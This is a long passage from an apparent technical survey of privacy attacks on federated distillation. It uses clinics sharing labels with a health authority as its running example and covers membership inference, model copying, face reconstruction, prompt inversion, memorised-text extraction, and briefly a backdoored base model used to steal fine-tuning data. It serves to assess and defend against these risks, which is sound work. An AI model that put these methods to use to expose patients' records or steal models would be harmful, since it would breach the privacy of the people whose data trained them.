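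Shi and colleagues call $\lambda$ the membership probability, a name that is easy to misread. A $\lambda$ of 0.998 means that a model that had never seen the message would produce a score this high about 0.2% of the time. The share of accusations that are right still depends on how many of the candidates are members.

The version above is the "offline" form of LiRA. The stronger "online" form also trains models that include the record, then compares the target with both groups to see which it resembles more. Jebreel and Sánchez (2026), in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, trained 256 models for each dataset to compare the two forms. On ordinary CIFAR-10 classifiers, the online form found 10.3% of members at a 0.1% false-positive rate, and the offline form found 3.3%.

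### Where the reference models come from

An attacker normally trains reference models on data that resemble the target's training data. But the server in federated distillation doesn't know what its clients' data look like, and its public set may have no labels to train on. References trained on the wrong mix of classes are useless because their scores differ from the target's on both members and non-members. Shi and colleagues found two substitutes among the labels the server already receives.

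In co-op LiRA, the other clients' models serve as references. The server first estimates every client's class mix and keeps only those clients whose mix has a KL divergence below 0.1 from the target's. It then needs no training, because all clients have already labelled the record. The method assumes that the record is not also in the other clients' files. It suits large groups of clients with similar data, and the clinics are not such a group. The authority would have at most four references for each clinic, too few for a good estimate of $\sigma$, and probably none for the third clinic. For example, the third clinic's divergence is 0.52 against a clinic with an estimated mix of 0.40, 0.15, 0.35 and 0.10.

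Distillation-based LiRA builds its reference models from the target's own labels. The server trains 32 student models to imitate the client, each on a random 80% of the public examples and never on the suspected record. The students and the client should agree on a record the client never trained on, but the client is often more confident than its students on a training record because it trained on the correct answer.

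The attack works only to the extent that students don't learn what the client memorised. The GPT-2 experiments by Behrens and Zdeborová suggest that soft labels can pass on some of it, and Shi and colleagues found a large gap between client and students only for some members. The attack therefore misses many training records, but it rarely mistakes other records for them.

In both variants, the server needs the target model's answer to the suspected record. It has no access to the model, and clients answer only what is in the public set, so the server adds the record to that set. The health authority doesn't choose the public questions, so it can test only messages that are already among them, for example because a patient also posted the question on a health forum that the public set draws from.

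### Results on images and shopping records

The table shows the share of members that the attacks found in DS-FL after the first round, at a 1% false-positive rate. Random guessing would find 1%.

| Private data | Distilled references, $\alpha = 10$ | Distilled, $\alpha = 1$ | Distilled, $\alpha = 0.1$ | Other clients as references, $\alpha = 10$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 35.76% | 29.28% | 12.89% | 21.96% |
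| CIFAR-10, public set from CIFAR-100 | 34.61% | 25.94% | 11.34% | not reported |
| CINIC-10 | 17.32% | 13.94% | 6.81% | 11.23% |
| Purchase | 5.91% | 5.64% | 5.04% | 4.08% |
| FashionMNIST | 1.85% | 1.71% | 1.39% | 1.80% |

The highest figure is serious because it means that, among 10,000 candidates with 100 members, the attack would correctly identify 36 members and wrongly flag 99 non-members. At a stricter threshold with a 0.1% false-positive rate, it still found 19.42% of members, which would mean 19 correct identifications and about 10 wrong ones. On FashionMNIST, the same attack barely beat guessing.

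The difference is probably due to memorisation, since a model's training records are easy to identify when it does much better on them than on new ones. A client that trained alone at $\alpha = 10$ classified 55% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, against 79% for FashionMNIST and 83% for Purchase. Accuracy doesn't explain everything, though, because CINIC-10 clients reached only 39% and still leaked about half as much as CIFAR-10 clients, perhaps because each had nearly twice as many images and a smaller network.

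Uneven data weakened the membership attack, while the attack on the class mix still worked well. A client with mostly cats is confident about every cat, including those it has never seen, so its confidence is a poor sign of membership. More training strengthened the membership attack. At $\alpha = 1$, it found 8.10% of members when clients trained for two epochs per round, 14.64% for four and 15.43% for six. In the main experiments, clients trained for 20 epochs before the first exchange, and the attack found 29.28%. The size of the public set mattered less. With 10,000 images instead of 5,000, the attack found 32.01%.

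At $\alpha = 10$ on CIFAR-10, distillation-based LiRA found fewer members in Cronus (32.69%) than in DS-FL. Shi and colleagues attribute this to the label format, since students imitate a model less well from probabilities than from logits. But a server can turn probabilities back into logits by taking logarithms, which would probably close most of the gap. FedMD leaked less than either (20.94%), again because of its initial public training, which here temporarily makes every suspected record a member.

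Distillation-based LiRA weakened over further rounds and then levelled off, while co-op LiRA stayed about the same. The clinics share their labels for only one round, when distillation-based LiRA works best.

### Records that a client refuses to label

A cautious client could decline to label any public example that is also in its training data. Shi and colleagues tested two ways around this with co-op LiRA on CIFAR-10 at $\alpha = 10$. In the first, the server distils a copy of the client's model from its other labels and uses the copy's answer for the missing record, which found 4.53% of members at a 1% false-positive rate. In the second, the server adds random noise to the record and asks the client to label the altered versions, which found 4.23%. The same attack found about 22% when clients labelled every example.

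The first of these figures matters most for the clinics, because a distilled copy needs no specially chosen questions. A federator that doesn't control the public set is in a slightly worse position than one whose client refuses to answer, because in the experiment the other clients still labelled the record and could serve as references. So on data as favourable as CIFAR-10, it might find about one in twenty-five members at this threshold, and fewer on less favourable data.

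Refusing to answer also has a flaw. If a clinic skips exactly the public questions that are in its files, the gaps in its table are a perfect membership test. To hide those questions, it would also have to skip many others chosen at random.

### Earlier attacks on federated distillation

Three earlier attacks also target federated distillation, mostly with a curious or malicious client as the attacker. In FD-Leaks, the attacking client uses its own model as a stand-in for the victim's. Because it knows which records that model was trained on, it can train a classifier to tell members from non-members by their scores, then apply the classifier to another client's scores. MIA-FedDL also attacks from a client but trains separate shadow models, which requires data like the victim's.

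In *GradDiff*, Wang, Wu and Guan (2024) describe a membership inference attack that clients or servers can run by comparing gradients instead of scores. Its active version, GradDrift, alters the target model during training to make membership easier to detect. They report better precision and recall than earlier methods on three datasets.

| Attack | Attacker | Needs data like the victim's | Accuracy reported by Shi and colleagues |
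|---|---|---|---|
| FD-Leaks | Client | No | Up to 75% (CIFAR-100) |
| MIA-FedDL | Client | Yes | 67.0% (CIFAR-100) |
| GradDiff | Client or server | Yes | 67.1% and 79.1% in two systems (CIFAR-10) |
| Distillation-based LiRA | Server | No | 82.0% (CIFAR-10, $\alpha = 10$) |

The attacks can't be ranked by these numbers, because the datasets and systems differ and average accuracy is a poor measure of exposure. Shi and colleagues argue that the older attacks would fail when clients have different class mixes, because shadow models would train on the wrong kind of data. That is plausible, but they did not run the older attacks, and their own method also fell to 63.5% accuracy at $\alpha = 0.1$.

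These three pose little threat to the clinics, because no clinic sees another's scores and the authority doesn't alter anybody's model. *Membership Inference Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* (Bai, Hu and colleagues, 2024) divides attacks on federated learning into those that use the exchanged updates and those that follow how a model's outputs change during training. Each clinic sends the authority a single table of labels, so the authority has neither the updates nor a series of outputs to follow.

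### Pretrained models leak less

The clients above all trained their image models from scratch or nearly so, whereas the clinics start from a pretrained model. Jebreel and Sánchez measured how much this matters by comparing three kinds of CIFAR-10 classifier. The first was trained in the usual way for such tests. The second was trained with standard measures against overfitting, such as dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network during training), and the third was pretrained and used the same measures. The loss ratio in the table is the average loss on test images divided by the average loss on training images.

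| CIFAR-10 classifier | Test accuracy | Loss ratio | Members found at 0.1% FPR, online | Offline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual training | 93.6% | 71 | 10.3% | 3.3% |
| Measures against overfitting | 94.1% | 1.9 | 2.7% | 0.5% |
| Pretrained, same measures | 97.0% | 1.4 | 0.5% | 0.1% |

The offline test, the version Shi and colleagues use, did no better than guessing on the pretrained classifiers, which were also the most accurate. The pretrained models leaked more with CIFAR-100's hundred classes, where the online test found 2.4% of members and the offline test found 0.3%.

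The loss ratio tracked the leakage much better than accuracy did. The first classifier in the table had a loss 71 times as high on new images as on its training images, though its accuracy fell only from 99.9% to 93.6%. A clinic can compute this ratio from its own messages before it sends any labels.

Jebreel and Sánchez also questioned how far an attacker can trust a positive result. Researchers usually set the threshold using the target's own members, which a real attacker doesn't know. Jebreel and Sánchez instead set it from shadow models and assumed that one candidate in ten was a member. Against the pretrained CIFAR-10 models, about 71% of the records that the online test flagged as members were members, and this share varied widely from model to model.

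### Fine-tuned language models

There seem to be no published tests of these attacks on language models whose owners exchange labels. Membership tests on federated language models, such as the one by Deng and colleagues, use gradients. The closest evidence comes from tests on single fine-tuned models.

In *Improving Membership Inference Attacks against Classification Models*, Shachor, Razinkov and colleagues (2023) attacked text classifiers with few classes, using outputs that a client's soft labels would also show, such as class probabilities and losses. The models included BERT and RoBERTa, fine-tuned to judge film reviews or grammar. The attacker trained a classifier on records known to be in or out of the training data. In its plain form, this attack found only 1.3% to 1.9% of members at a 1% false-positive rate, with an AUC between 0.58 and 0.66. On one set of film reviews, the LoRA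 model leaked less (AUC 0.59) than the fully fine-tuned one (0.66).

The improved attack splits the records into groups of 50 members and 50 non-members, tries many attack models on each group, and keeps the best. This raised the AUC to between 0.68 and 0.74, but much of the gain is probably luck. Each attack model is tested on only about 25 members and 25 non-members, and with so few records the AUC of a useless attack typically differs from 0.5 by about 0.08. Keeping the best of dozens of attempts can therefore make a useless attack look successful. The gain was largest on a model trained with differential privacy, which should have leaked the least about its training records.

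Leakage could be higher than the plain figures, however, because that attack uses no reference models. In the CIFAR-10 tests by Jebreel and Sánchez, an attack without references found 0.1% of members at a 0.1% false-positive rate, the same as guessing, while LiRA found 10.3% on the same models. For four-class labels, the evidence therefore suggests that most messages leak little, but nobody has tried the strongest test.

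Labels over a whole vocabulary can help reveal whether a record was in a client's training data. *LoRA-Leak* (Ran, He and colleagues, 2025) evaluates fifteen membership tests on language models fine-tuned with LoRA. After three epochs, the best test reached an AUC of 0.765 on Llama-2 models trained on AG News, the four-topic news data, and 0.775 on medical exam questions. After ten epochs, its AUC was close to 1. The test takes the tokens to which the model gave the lowest probabilities and compares each one's probability with those of all other tokens in the vocabulary. It then subtracts the same score for the pretrained model. The pretrained model, which the health authority already has, was a better reference than models trained for the purpose.

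Ran and colleagues assumed full access to the model, but this test needs only next-token probabilities, which a client supplies when it sends a distribution for every position in a text. It should therefore be easier to tell whether a text was in a clinic's training data when the clinic helps build a model for drafting replies than when it only sorts messages, at least for texts in the public set.

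Chen, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models*, improved on such tests by changing how they combine the evidence from individual tokens. For each token, the attacker subtracts the fine-tuned model's loss from the pretrained model's. A few tokens can dominate the average of these differences. For example, fine-tuning on medical text makes medical terms much more likely, whether or not the text being tested was in the training data.

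Suppose a message from the training data has the per-token differences 0.1, 0.2, −0.1, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.2, and an outside message has 4.0, −0.2, −0.1, −0.3, 0.1 and −0.2, where the 4.0 belongs to a drug name. The averages are 0.13 and 0.55, so the outside message looks more like a member. Chen and colleagues instead slide a short window along the text and count the windows where the fine-tuned model does better. With windows of three tokens, it does better in all four windows of the training message and in one of the four windows of the outside message.

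In their experiments, the attack combined windows of several sizes. Across eleven datasets, it found an average of 14.6% of members at a 1% false-positive rate, compared with 5.2% for the best earlier attack, and its average AUC was 0.839, compared with 0.754. The attacker needs the loss on every token of the suspected text, so the scheme by Dubey and Huo, in which clients send one next-token distribution per text, would not provide enough information.

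Exposure also varies widely between models. *Order of Magnitude Speedups for LLM Membership Inference* (2024) reports LiRA results on Wikipedia text with eight reference models from the Pythia family. At a 1% false-positive rate, the attack found 72% of members for a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model, 52% for an OPT model of similar size, and 11% for a 7-billion-parameter Llama. Preparing the reference models took 110 hours, which would be feasible for a determined federator.

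Choosing which layers to fine-tune can reduce the exposure with little loss in model quality. In the AG News tests by Ran and colleagues, a Llama-2 model with adapters on all the layers they considered had an AUC of 0.765. With adapters only on the layers that shrink each block's internal vector back to its normal size, the AUC was 0.585, while perplexity on new texts rose only from 1.098 to 1.110. Very high dropout also reduced the AUC, by up to 0.154, while the models stayed about as useful.

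## Copying a client's model and recovering private content

A membership test only scores messages the federator already has. The federator can also use a clinic's labels to build a copy of the clinic's model, and the copy will answer questions the clinic never labelled. In other attacks, the federator tries to recover content it has never seen.

### Training a copy from one client's labels

The health authority already trains a model on the average of the five clinics' tables. If it trains a second model on the third clinic's table alone, that model learns to sort messages the way that clinic's model does. Security researchers call this model stealing and have mostly studied it on commercial models that answer users' queries. Attackers can choose the inputs to those models, but the authority is limited to the public set.

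Wan and colleagues designed AdaMSA (adaptive model stealing attack) for systems in which the server receives a new set of labels from each client every round. For each public input, the server combines the client's logits $p^t$ from the current round $T$ and the $T_0$ rounds before it:

$$\hat p^{T} = \sum_{t=T-T_0}^{T} \frac{t}{Z}\, p^{t}, \qquad Z = \sum_{t=T-T_0}^{T} t.$$

It then trains its copy to match these targets on the public inputs, using the cross-entropy loss, and repeats this in the next round. With $T_0 = 3$, the target in round 10 weights the client's logits from rounds 7 to 10 by 7/34, 8/34, 9/34 and 10/34. If the logits for some class in those rounds were 1.0, 2.0, 1.5 and 2.5, the target is 1.81. By round 30 the weights all lie between 0.24 and 0.26, so the sum is almost a plain average.

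The tests used small image classifiers in three settings, each with ten clients. In one, each client held 30 images of handwriting from EMNIST, and the public set was MNIST, a similar collection of handwritten digits. In the other two, each client held 1,000 photographs of house numbers from SVHN, and the public images were either photographs of animals and vehicles from CIFAR-10 or the first 20 classes of TinyImageNet, a collection of small photographs. For comparison, Wan and colleagues also drew public images from the private dataset. The table gives accuracy on private test images.

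| Private images | Public images | Client's model | Copy from the last round's labels | Copy from the weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwriting | Same dataset | 83.4% | 80.1% | 83.8% |
| Handwriting | MNIST | 83.0% | 79.4% | 82.7% |
| House numbers | Same dataset | 71.1% | 68.8% | 71.3% |
| House numbers | CIFAR-10 | 53.6% | 52.2% | 53.8% |
| House numbers | TinyImageNet | 51.1% | 51.2% | 53.5% |

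The copies were about as accurate as the originals, even when the public images had nothing to do with house numbers. Unrelated public images lowered the accuracy of the clients' own models by 18 to 20 points, and the copies' accuracy fell with it. The attack also worked when clients had uneven data and when the copy and the original had different architectures. A two-layer copy of an eight-layer network scored 75.3%, compared with 75.1% for the original.

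A copy can match its original's accuracy without imitating it closely. Two models that are right on 53.6% and 53.8% of the images could both be right on as few as 7% of them. Wan and colleagues measured accuracy but not how often the two models agree. Also, all ten clients held similar images in the main tests, so a model trained on the averaged labels might have been as accurate as a copy of one client.

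In the variant most relevant to the clinics, clients send labels only once, and the copies came within four points of the client's model in all three settings. AdaMSA did two to three points better than the simpler attacks in most comparisons, probably because of other differences in training, since a single exchange leaves no past labels for it to combine. The authority could also start its copy from the clinics' base model, which should help.

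### The bound on the copy's error

Wan and colleagues also derive a bound. Suppose a share $\alpha$ of the public set comes from the same source as the private data and the rest from elsewhere. For a copy $h$, let $\epsilon_{mix}(h)$ be its error rate on this mixed public set and $\epsilon_{priv}(h)$ its error rate on private data. Then

$$|\epsilon_{mix}(h) - \epsilon_{priv}(h)| \le (1-\alpha)\left(\tfrac{1}{2}d + \lambda\right).$$

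The term $d$, between 0 and 2, measures how much a pair of models' disagreement rate can differ between the two sources, and $\lambda$ is the lowest combined error that a single model can reach on both sources. With $\alpha = 0.8$, $d = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.1$, the right-hand side is 0.12. A copy that is wrong on 5% of the public set is then wrong on at most 17% of the private data.

When the bound is small, an attacker's success on public inputs therefore carries over to private ones. A large bound doesn't protect the client. If the public set is entirely unrelated, $\alpha$ is 0 and $d$ may be close to 2, so the right-hand side is about 1 and rules nothing out. The bound explains why a well-matched public set makes copying easy, but not why copying also worked with CIFAR-10. The earlier linear model explains that better, because its outputs on enough independent inputs determine its weights,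 whatever the inputs show.

The experiments are consistent with the first half of this. As Wan and colleagues raised $\alpha$, the clients' models and the copies improved together. This is hard to avoid because the authority's legitimate training and the theft apply the same procedure to the same kind of label. Wan and colleagues propose a defence that perturbs the logits before the client sends them.

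### What a copy adds for an attacker

The clinic answers only 10,000 public questions, but the authority can query its copy of the clinic's model with any text, as often as it likes. It could run hundreds of ambiguous messages through the copy to estimate the clinic's class mix, or run a membership test on the copy's output for a suspected patient message.

The second use works poorly. In the refusal experiment by Shi and colleagues, answers from a copy exposed far fewer members than answers from the client's model, probably because a copy picks up little of that model's unusual confidence on particular records.

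A copy also doesn't contain the clinic's files, and its weights generally differ from those of the clinic's model. Many different sets of weights produce the same answers, and four-class labels on 10,000 questions supply only 30,000 independent numbers, far fewer than the number of weights in a typical adapter. Wan and colleagues warn that attackers could use a stolen model for gradient-based attacks. Those attacks also need the gradients that the client computed on its private records, which a client in federated distillation never sends.

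The usual way to extract training text from a model, described in *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (2025), is to generate a large amount of text from it and then use membership inference to pick out the passages that probably come from its training data. This requires a copy that can generate text. A copy of a four-class classifier can't, but a copy trained on next-token distributions can, so this risk arises only if the clinics help to build a model that drafts replies.

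### Recovering a typical image of a class

Takahashi, Liu and Liu (2023) tried to recover private data directly in *Breaching FedMD*. Their clients trained face-recognition models, in which each class is one person. The server aimed to produce clear pictures of people whose clear photographs only the clients had.

The attack needs a public set with two parts. One contains ordinary photographs of people who are not targets. The other contains photographs of everyone, including the targets, showing them masked, blurred or much younger than in the private photographs. The server therefore already has, for example, a masked photograph of the person whose face the attack is meant to recover.

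The server trains its own model on the public images. Each ordinary public photograph then gives it two probability vectors, one from the client's model and one from its own. It trains a network, the inverter, to reconstruct the photograph from the two vectors. The inverter never sees a private photograph, so the server has to guess which vectors a private photograph would produce. It bases this guess on a difference in confidence. A client's model trained on clear photographs of a person should recognise that person with certainty, while the server's model should be unsure.

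To recover a target person's face, the server sets the client's vector to 1 for that person and 0 for everyone else. The server's own vector is nearly flat. With 1,000 people and the settings Takahashi and colleagues used, its value is 0.00122 for the target and 0.00100 for everyone else. The inverter turns these two made-up vectors into an image of a face. The server repeats this for every client and keeps the image that is clearest and least like the others, because the faces recovered from clients that never trained on the person tend to look similar.

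The table shows how often the attack succeeded with ten clients. FedGEMS is a related system with a larger server model, and DS-FL uses unlabelled public data, as the clinics do.

| | Blurred faces (FaceScrub) | Young faces (LAG) | Masked faces (LFW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedMD | 74.5% | 63.5% | 79.0% |
| FedGEMS | 20.0% | 26.5% | 71.5% |
| DS-FL | 62.5% | 15.0% | 15.5% |
| Federated averaging, attack on gradients | 95% | 98.5% | 85.5% |

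A reconstruction counts as successful if it resembles the average private photograph of the right person more than the average photograph of anyone else, as measured by SSIM, an image similarity metric. This is a modest standard, and many successful images are noisy. Still, guessing among 200 target people would succeed less than 1% of the time, so the attack clearly identifies people. Shrinking the public part of the data lowered the FedMD success rates to between 47% and 73%.

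Some of the resemblance may come from the public photographs rather than the labels. Takahashi and colleagues used image-editing networks to remove masks, age faces or sharpen blurred pictures, and steered the reconstructions towards the edited pictures. On all three datasets, the edited pictures were more similar to the private photographs than the main reconstructions were. On masked faces, for example, the similarity was 0.92 for the edited pictures and 0.48 for the reconstructions, where 1 means identical. But when the server left out the edited pictures, the attack still succeeded in 65% to 77% of cases against FedMD, so the labels did contain information about the faces.

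The attack produces a typical image of a class but cannot reproduce a particular private photograph. The client never sends an output for a private photograph. The server uses the same invented pair of vectors for every photograph of the same person, so the pair contains nothing about the pose, background or lighting of a particular one. Takahashi and colleagues state this limit.

Recovering a typical image for a class is harmful when the class is a person. *Language Model Inversion* (Morris, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) makes this point about face recognition, where any image recovered for a class looks like that person's training images. The clinics' classes are appointment, billing, symptoms and medication, and a typical medication message identifies nobody. The attack would be a real concern if a clinic trained a model to recognise which patient had written a message, although there seems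 to be no published version of it for text.

### Recovering hidden prompts from next-token probabilities

Distributions over a whole vocabulary contain much more information than four-class labels. Morris and colleagues showed this for prompts, the text a model receives before it writes. They trained a second language model to predict an instruction from the probability vector that the instruction had produced, using about 2.3 million such pairs. Given only next-token probabilities, their method recovered 27% of hidden prompts word for word from the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 and 23% from its chat version. Much of the information was in the tokens with very low probabilities. When they replaced one early word in a text with a synonym, the KL divergence between the old and new predictions could fall to almost zero, while the low-probability entries still differed.

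Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, explain why the vector is so informative. Just before its output, a language model summarises the text so far in a vector $h$, the hidden state. For the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 it has 4,096 entries. The logit for token $i$ is $w_i \cdot h$, where $w_i$ is a fixed row of the output layer, so for any two tokens

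$$\log p_i - \log p_j = (w_i - w_j)\cdot h.$$

About 4,100 of the 32,000 probabilities are therefore enough to determine $h$, up to a linear transformation if the attacker doesn't know the $w_i$. If the clinics' adapters leave the output layer unchanged, the health authority knows the $w_i$ and could compute $h$. Four-class labels give it three such equations per text instead of thousands.

Rounding the logits does little to prevent this. In the scheme by Dubey and Huo, rounding to 4 bits over a range of −40 to 40 causes a typical error of about 1.5 in each logit. But GPT-2's 50,257 logits depend on only 768 unknowns. The federator can remove the random offsets and fit these unknowns to all the logits, which reduces the typical error to about 0.2 in the fitted logits.

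Nazir and colleagues used probabilities from many successive tokens instead of one, and recovered 51% of hidden prompts exactly from the chat version of Llama-2. The best earlier result was 23%. On requests to write code, which differed from the inverter's training data, they recovered 60%, up from 17%. The method did much worse on system messages, the standing instructions a service gives its model, and an inverter trained on one model worked poorly on another. On the newer Llama 3, the method recovered 33% of prompts.

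In the basic clinic procedure, the prompt is the public question, which the authority already has, so there is no hidden prompt to recover. Morris and colleagues explicitly aim to recover prompts, not training data. The risk appears if a clinic puts private text in front of each question, such as its own triage rules or ten sorted patient messages as examples. The same text would then influence thousands of label vectors for known questions, which should make it easier to recover than a prompt whose output the attacker sees only once.

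Sending only the chosen tokens would not necessarily remove that risk. *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion* (2025) presents an attack that recovers prompts from a model's written output alone, but it assumes full access to the model. The authority has full access to the base model but not to the clinic's fine-tuned one. The simplest precaution is for the clinics to put nothing private in their prompts.

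### Extracting memorised text

To test whether a model reproduces memorised training text, researchers usually split a training passage into a 50-token beginning and a 50-token continuation, give the model the beginning and check whether it produces the continuation exactly. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) describes this test.

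A federator with only the clinics' labels can't run this test freely. Suppose a public text contains "My name is Anna Weber and my patient number is 5512", and one clinic's files list a patient of that name with the number 4071. The clinic's distribution after "number is" might favour 4, which would expose the first digit. But the next distribution is for what follows the 5 in the public text, so the federator doesn't see what the model predicts after a 4. To recover the remaining digits, it would need the clinic's model or a good copy.

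If a model has memorised its training data, an attacker who can query it may recover much of that data. Segal, Elovici and Shabtai (2026), in *Provably Protecting Fine-Tuned LLMs from Training Data Extraction while Preserving Utility*, fine-tuned a Llama-2 model on 3,000 invented names, each with a ten-digit number. They then gave the model each name, fed each predicted digit back in, and recovered the whole number for 73% of names. For names outside the training data, the rate was practically zero. But they trained for 50 epochs to encourage memorisation, far longer than a clinic would need to train a useful model.

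Furukawa and Oprea (2026) used a more realistic set-up in *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models*. They added invented personal details to real medical and legal questions from Reddit, turned the questions into conversations, and fully fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on them, keeping the version that did best on held-out data. The attacker knows a person's name, can query the model and sees token probabilities. The attack searches for complete answers, such as whole city names, then subtracts from each answer's score how likely the answer is without the person's name.

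Suppose the model gives London a log-likelihood of −2.0 after a patient's name and −1.9 after a general prompt, and gives Ely −4.0 and −9.0. London is more likely after both prompts, but the name raises only Ely's score, so the attack ranks Ely first.

On the medical data, the top 50 guesses included the correct city in 15.7% of attempts, the correct email address in 15.9%, and the correct date of birth in 0.2%. With only five guesses, the rates for cities and email addresses fell to 2.5% and 4.6%. These rates include some lucky guesses that the base model could have made, since people often build email addresses from their names. Furukawa and Oprea found that an attacker who knew more about the person, such as a summary of their symptoms, could do substantially better.

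LoRA seems to lower the risk considerably. Wang and Li (2025), in *Leaner Training, Lower Leakage*, fine-tuned GPT-2 on scientific papers repeated up to 20 times and generated 1,000 texts from each model. With 20 repetitions, over half of the texts paraphrased training passages after full fine-tuning. After LoRA, the share stayed close to zero. They also fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on patients' questions and doctors' answers, and fewer than five of its 1,000 texts were very similar to a training example.

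These results show that LoRA models rarely repeat training text unprompted, but the models may still retain information about it. Wang and Li did not test stronger extraction attacks or attacks that start from a person's name, and membership tests by Ran and colleagues found clear traces of training texts in LoRA models.

All this assumes that the base model has no backdoor. *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs* (2025) shows that whoever releases a base model can plant a backdoor in it and later extract others' fine-tuning data, even with only query access. Under ideal conditions, the attack recovered nearly all training queries perfectly. An honest-but-curious authority would not do this, but the clinics should still care who supplied their base model, especially if the same party can write the public texts and so include the backdoor's trigger in them.

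### Attacks still untested on exchanged labels

The published experiments described here on copying and inversion in federated distillation all used image classifiers. No one seems to have published an attempt to copy a fine-tuned language model from the labels it sends to a federator, to recover a client's private prompt from a table of such labels, or to extract personal details from a copied model.

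Copying a four-class sorter would probably work, because a model already learns the task from labels in the authority's training. Copying a model that writes text is harder. Dubey and Huo trained a student on 2,048 next-token distributions per round, and it performed far worse than a model made by averaging the clients' weights. A copy trained on that few labels would probably retain little of what a clinic's model had memorised. Distributions for every position in 10,000 texts would give the federator over a thousand times as many vectors, and the result could be quite different.

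A test would not need real patient data. Segal and colleagues inserted made-up phrases of three random words into a training set, three times each, and trained a model for five epochs. They measured how highly the model ranked each phrase among all possible ones. On average the phrases ranked in the top $2^{-28}$, or about one in 270 million, compared with about one in three for phrases the model had not seen. Researchers could run the same measurement on a copy trained only on the client's labels. Comparing the phrases' ranks in the client's model and in the copy would show how much memorised text passes through the labels.

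## What the federator's finished model still reveals

The health authority may give its sorting model to the clinics or put it on a public website, where anyone can type in a message and see the four probabilities. These users never see a clinic's labels, but the model learned about the clinics' patients only from those labels, so its answers may reveal some of what the labels reveal.

The federator trains its student only on the public texts and the averaged labels, so no attack on the student can do better than the best possible attack on those labels. In practice, attacks often fall well short of the best possible one, and the student is sometimes easier to attack than the labels.

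### Membership tests on a distilled student

Jagielski, Nasr and colleagues (2023) ran the first careful test in *Students Parrot Their Teachers*. They split each of four datasets into private records for the teacher and separate records for the student, which trained only on the teacher's soft labels. The datasets were CIFAR-10 images, shopping records, hospital records and Wikipedia text, for which they used a very small four-layer GPT-2. Their attack extends the online form of LiRA to the whole distillation procedure, replacing single reference models with 100 teacher–student pairs.

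Distillation reduced the attack's average accuracy, but it protected some records much better than others. For 5% of the records in each dataset, attacking the student instead of the teacher lowered the attacker's accuracy by less than 8 percentage points on CIFAR-10, less than 5 on the shopping data and less than 4 on the hospital data. Records that were easy to identify from the teacher also tended to be easy to identify from the student, so a clinic that trains a less leaky model probably also protects its patients from people who query the student.

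Jagielski and colleagues tried to infer membership from the teacher's answers to other images, to explain how a student can expose a record it never saw. One private record was a photograph of a red parrot labelled "bird". Using the teacher's answers to ten other images, they could tell with 73% accuracy whether the parrot had been in the teacher's training data. Only two of the ten showed birds, but the others had similar red colours, and a teacher trained on the parrot gave them a slightly higher probability of "bird". The informative entry in each label was the one for "bird", whatever the image showed. This fits the kernel formula, in which training on a record raises the logit of its class on every similar input.

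A federator could use this method to test a patient's message that is not among the public questions by looking at the "symptoms" entries for related questions. But on CIFAR-10, the method found only 0.1% of members at a 0.01% false-positive rate. It also required 4,000 trained models, which kept the researchers from trying it on text.

The attack on the student worked better than this attack on the labels, although the student contains no information that the labels lack. Training a student seems to combine weak evidence from many labels into one answer about the record. The authority might therefore learn more about a clinic by querying a student than by searching the table directly.

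Removing near-duplicates of private records from the public set reduced the leakage, and so did using a low distillation temperature. Lowering the temperature from 4 to 0.1 cut the share of members found at a 0.1% false-positive rate by a factor of about four, with little change in accuracy. The low temperature protects only against people who query the student, because a federator that holds the labels can undo it.

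### Six ways to distil a language model

Zhang, Shamsabadi and colleagues (2025), in *Membership and Memorization in LLM Knowledge Distillation*, tested larger language models. They used 11,000 instruction-answer pairs from Dolly, a collection written by employees of the software company Databricks. Half served as the teacher's private data and half as the public set. The teachers were GPT-2 XL, OPT with 2.7 billion parameters and LLaMA-2 with 7 billion, and each taught smaller models of its own family. The researchers then used seven membership tests to try to separate 1,000 of the teacher's records from 1,000 others.

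The teachers leaked heavily. At a 1% false-positive rate, the best test for each teacher found 62% to 71% of members. The table shows averages over all the tests for the GPT-2 family and, for the students, over the six distillation methods.

| GPT-2 model | Parameters | Answer quality relative to the teacher | Average AUC | Members found at 5% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XL (teacher) | 1.5 billion | 100% | 0.91 | 61% |
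| Large | 774 million | 86% | 0.61 | 7.4% |
| Medium | 355 million | 83% | 0.59 | 6.7% |
| Small | 124 million | 78% | 0.58 | 6.4% |

The student models leaked much less about the training data than their teacher did. At a 1% false-positive rate, where guessing would find 1% of training-set members, the tests found about 1.6% from GPT-2 students and 1.8% from OPT students. Smaller students leaked less but also gave worse answers.

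These averages include weak tests. The best test, which compares the student's loss with that of an unrelated language model, had an AUC of about 0.68 against GPT-2 Large. Zhang and colleagues present this as 69% of the teacher's AUC. But random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and above that baseline the student retains a little over a third of the teacher's leakage. They conclude that no method protects the teacher's data. None protects it completely, but the protection was substantial on average. Unlike Jagielski's group, they did not check how it varied between records.

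The six methods differ in the text the student trains on and in the loss. Plain distillation uses the public texts and the KL divergence, as the health authority does. In SeqKD the student learns from answers the teacher generates, and in ImitKD it learns from its own answers. On OPT models, these three methods gave AUCs 8% to 13% higher than the other three (GKD, MiniLLM and DistiLLM). SeqKD leaked the most at low false-positive rates, probably because a teacher that has memorised private sentences generates some of them in the student's training text.

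The other three methods use, at least in part, the reverse KL divergence, which swaps the roles of teacher and student. Suppose the teacher gives two words a probability of 0.5 each and the student gives them 0.99 and 0.01. The ordinary KL divergence is 1.61 and the reverse is 0.64, so the reverse loss penalizes a student less for reproducing only part of the teacher's distribution. When Zhang and colleagues changed only the loss, the ordinary KL gave the highest AUC (0.76 on GPT-2 Large) and the reverse KL the lowest. Training on more of the student's own text increased the leakage, from an AUC of 0.69 to 0.76 on the same model.

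The type of task mattered even more. The AUC was close to 0.90 for creative writing, general questions and brainstorming, but below 0.60 for classification, summarising and questions about a given text. This is mildly reassuring for clinics that only sort messages.

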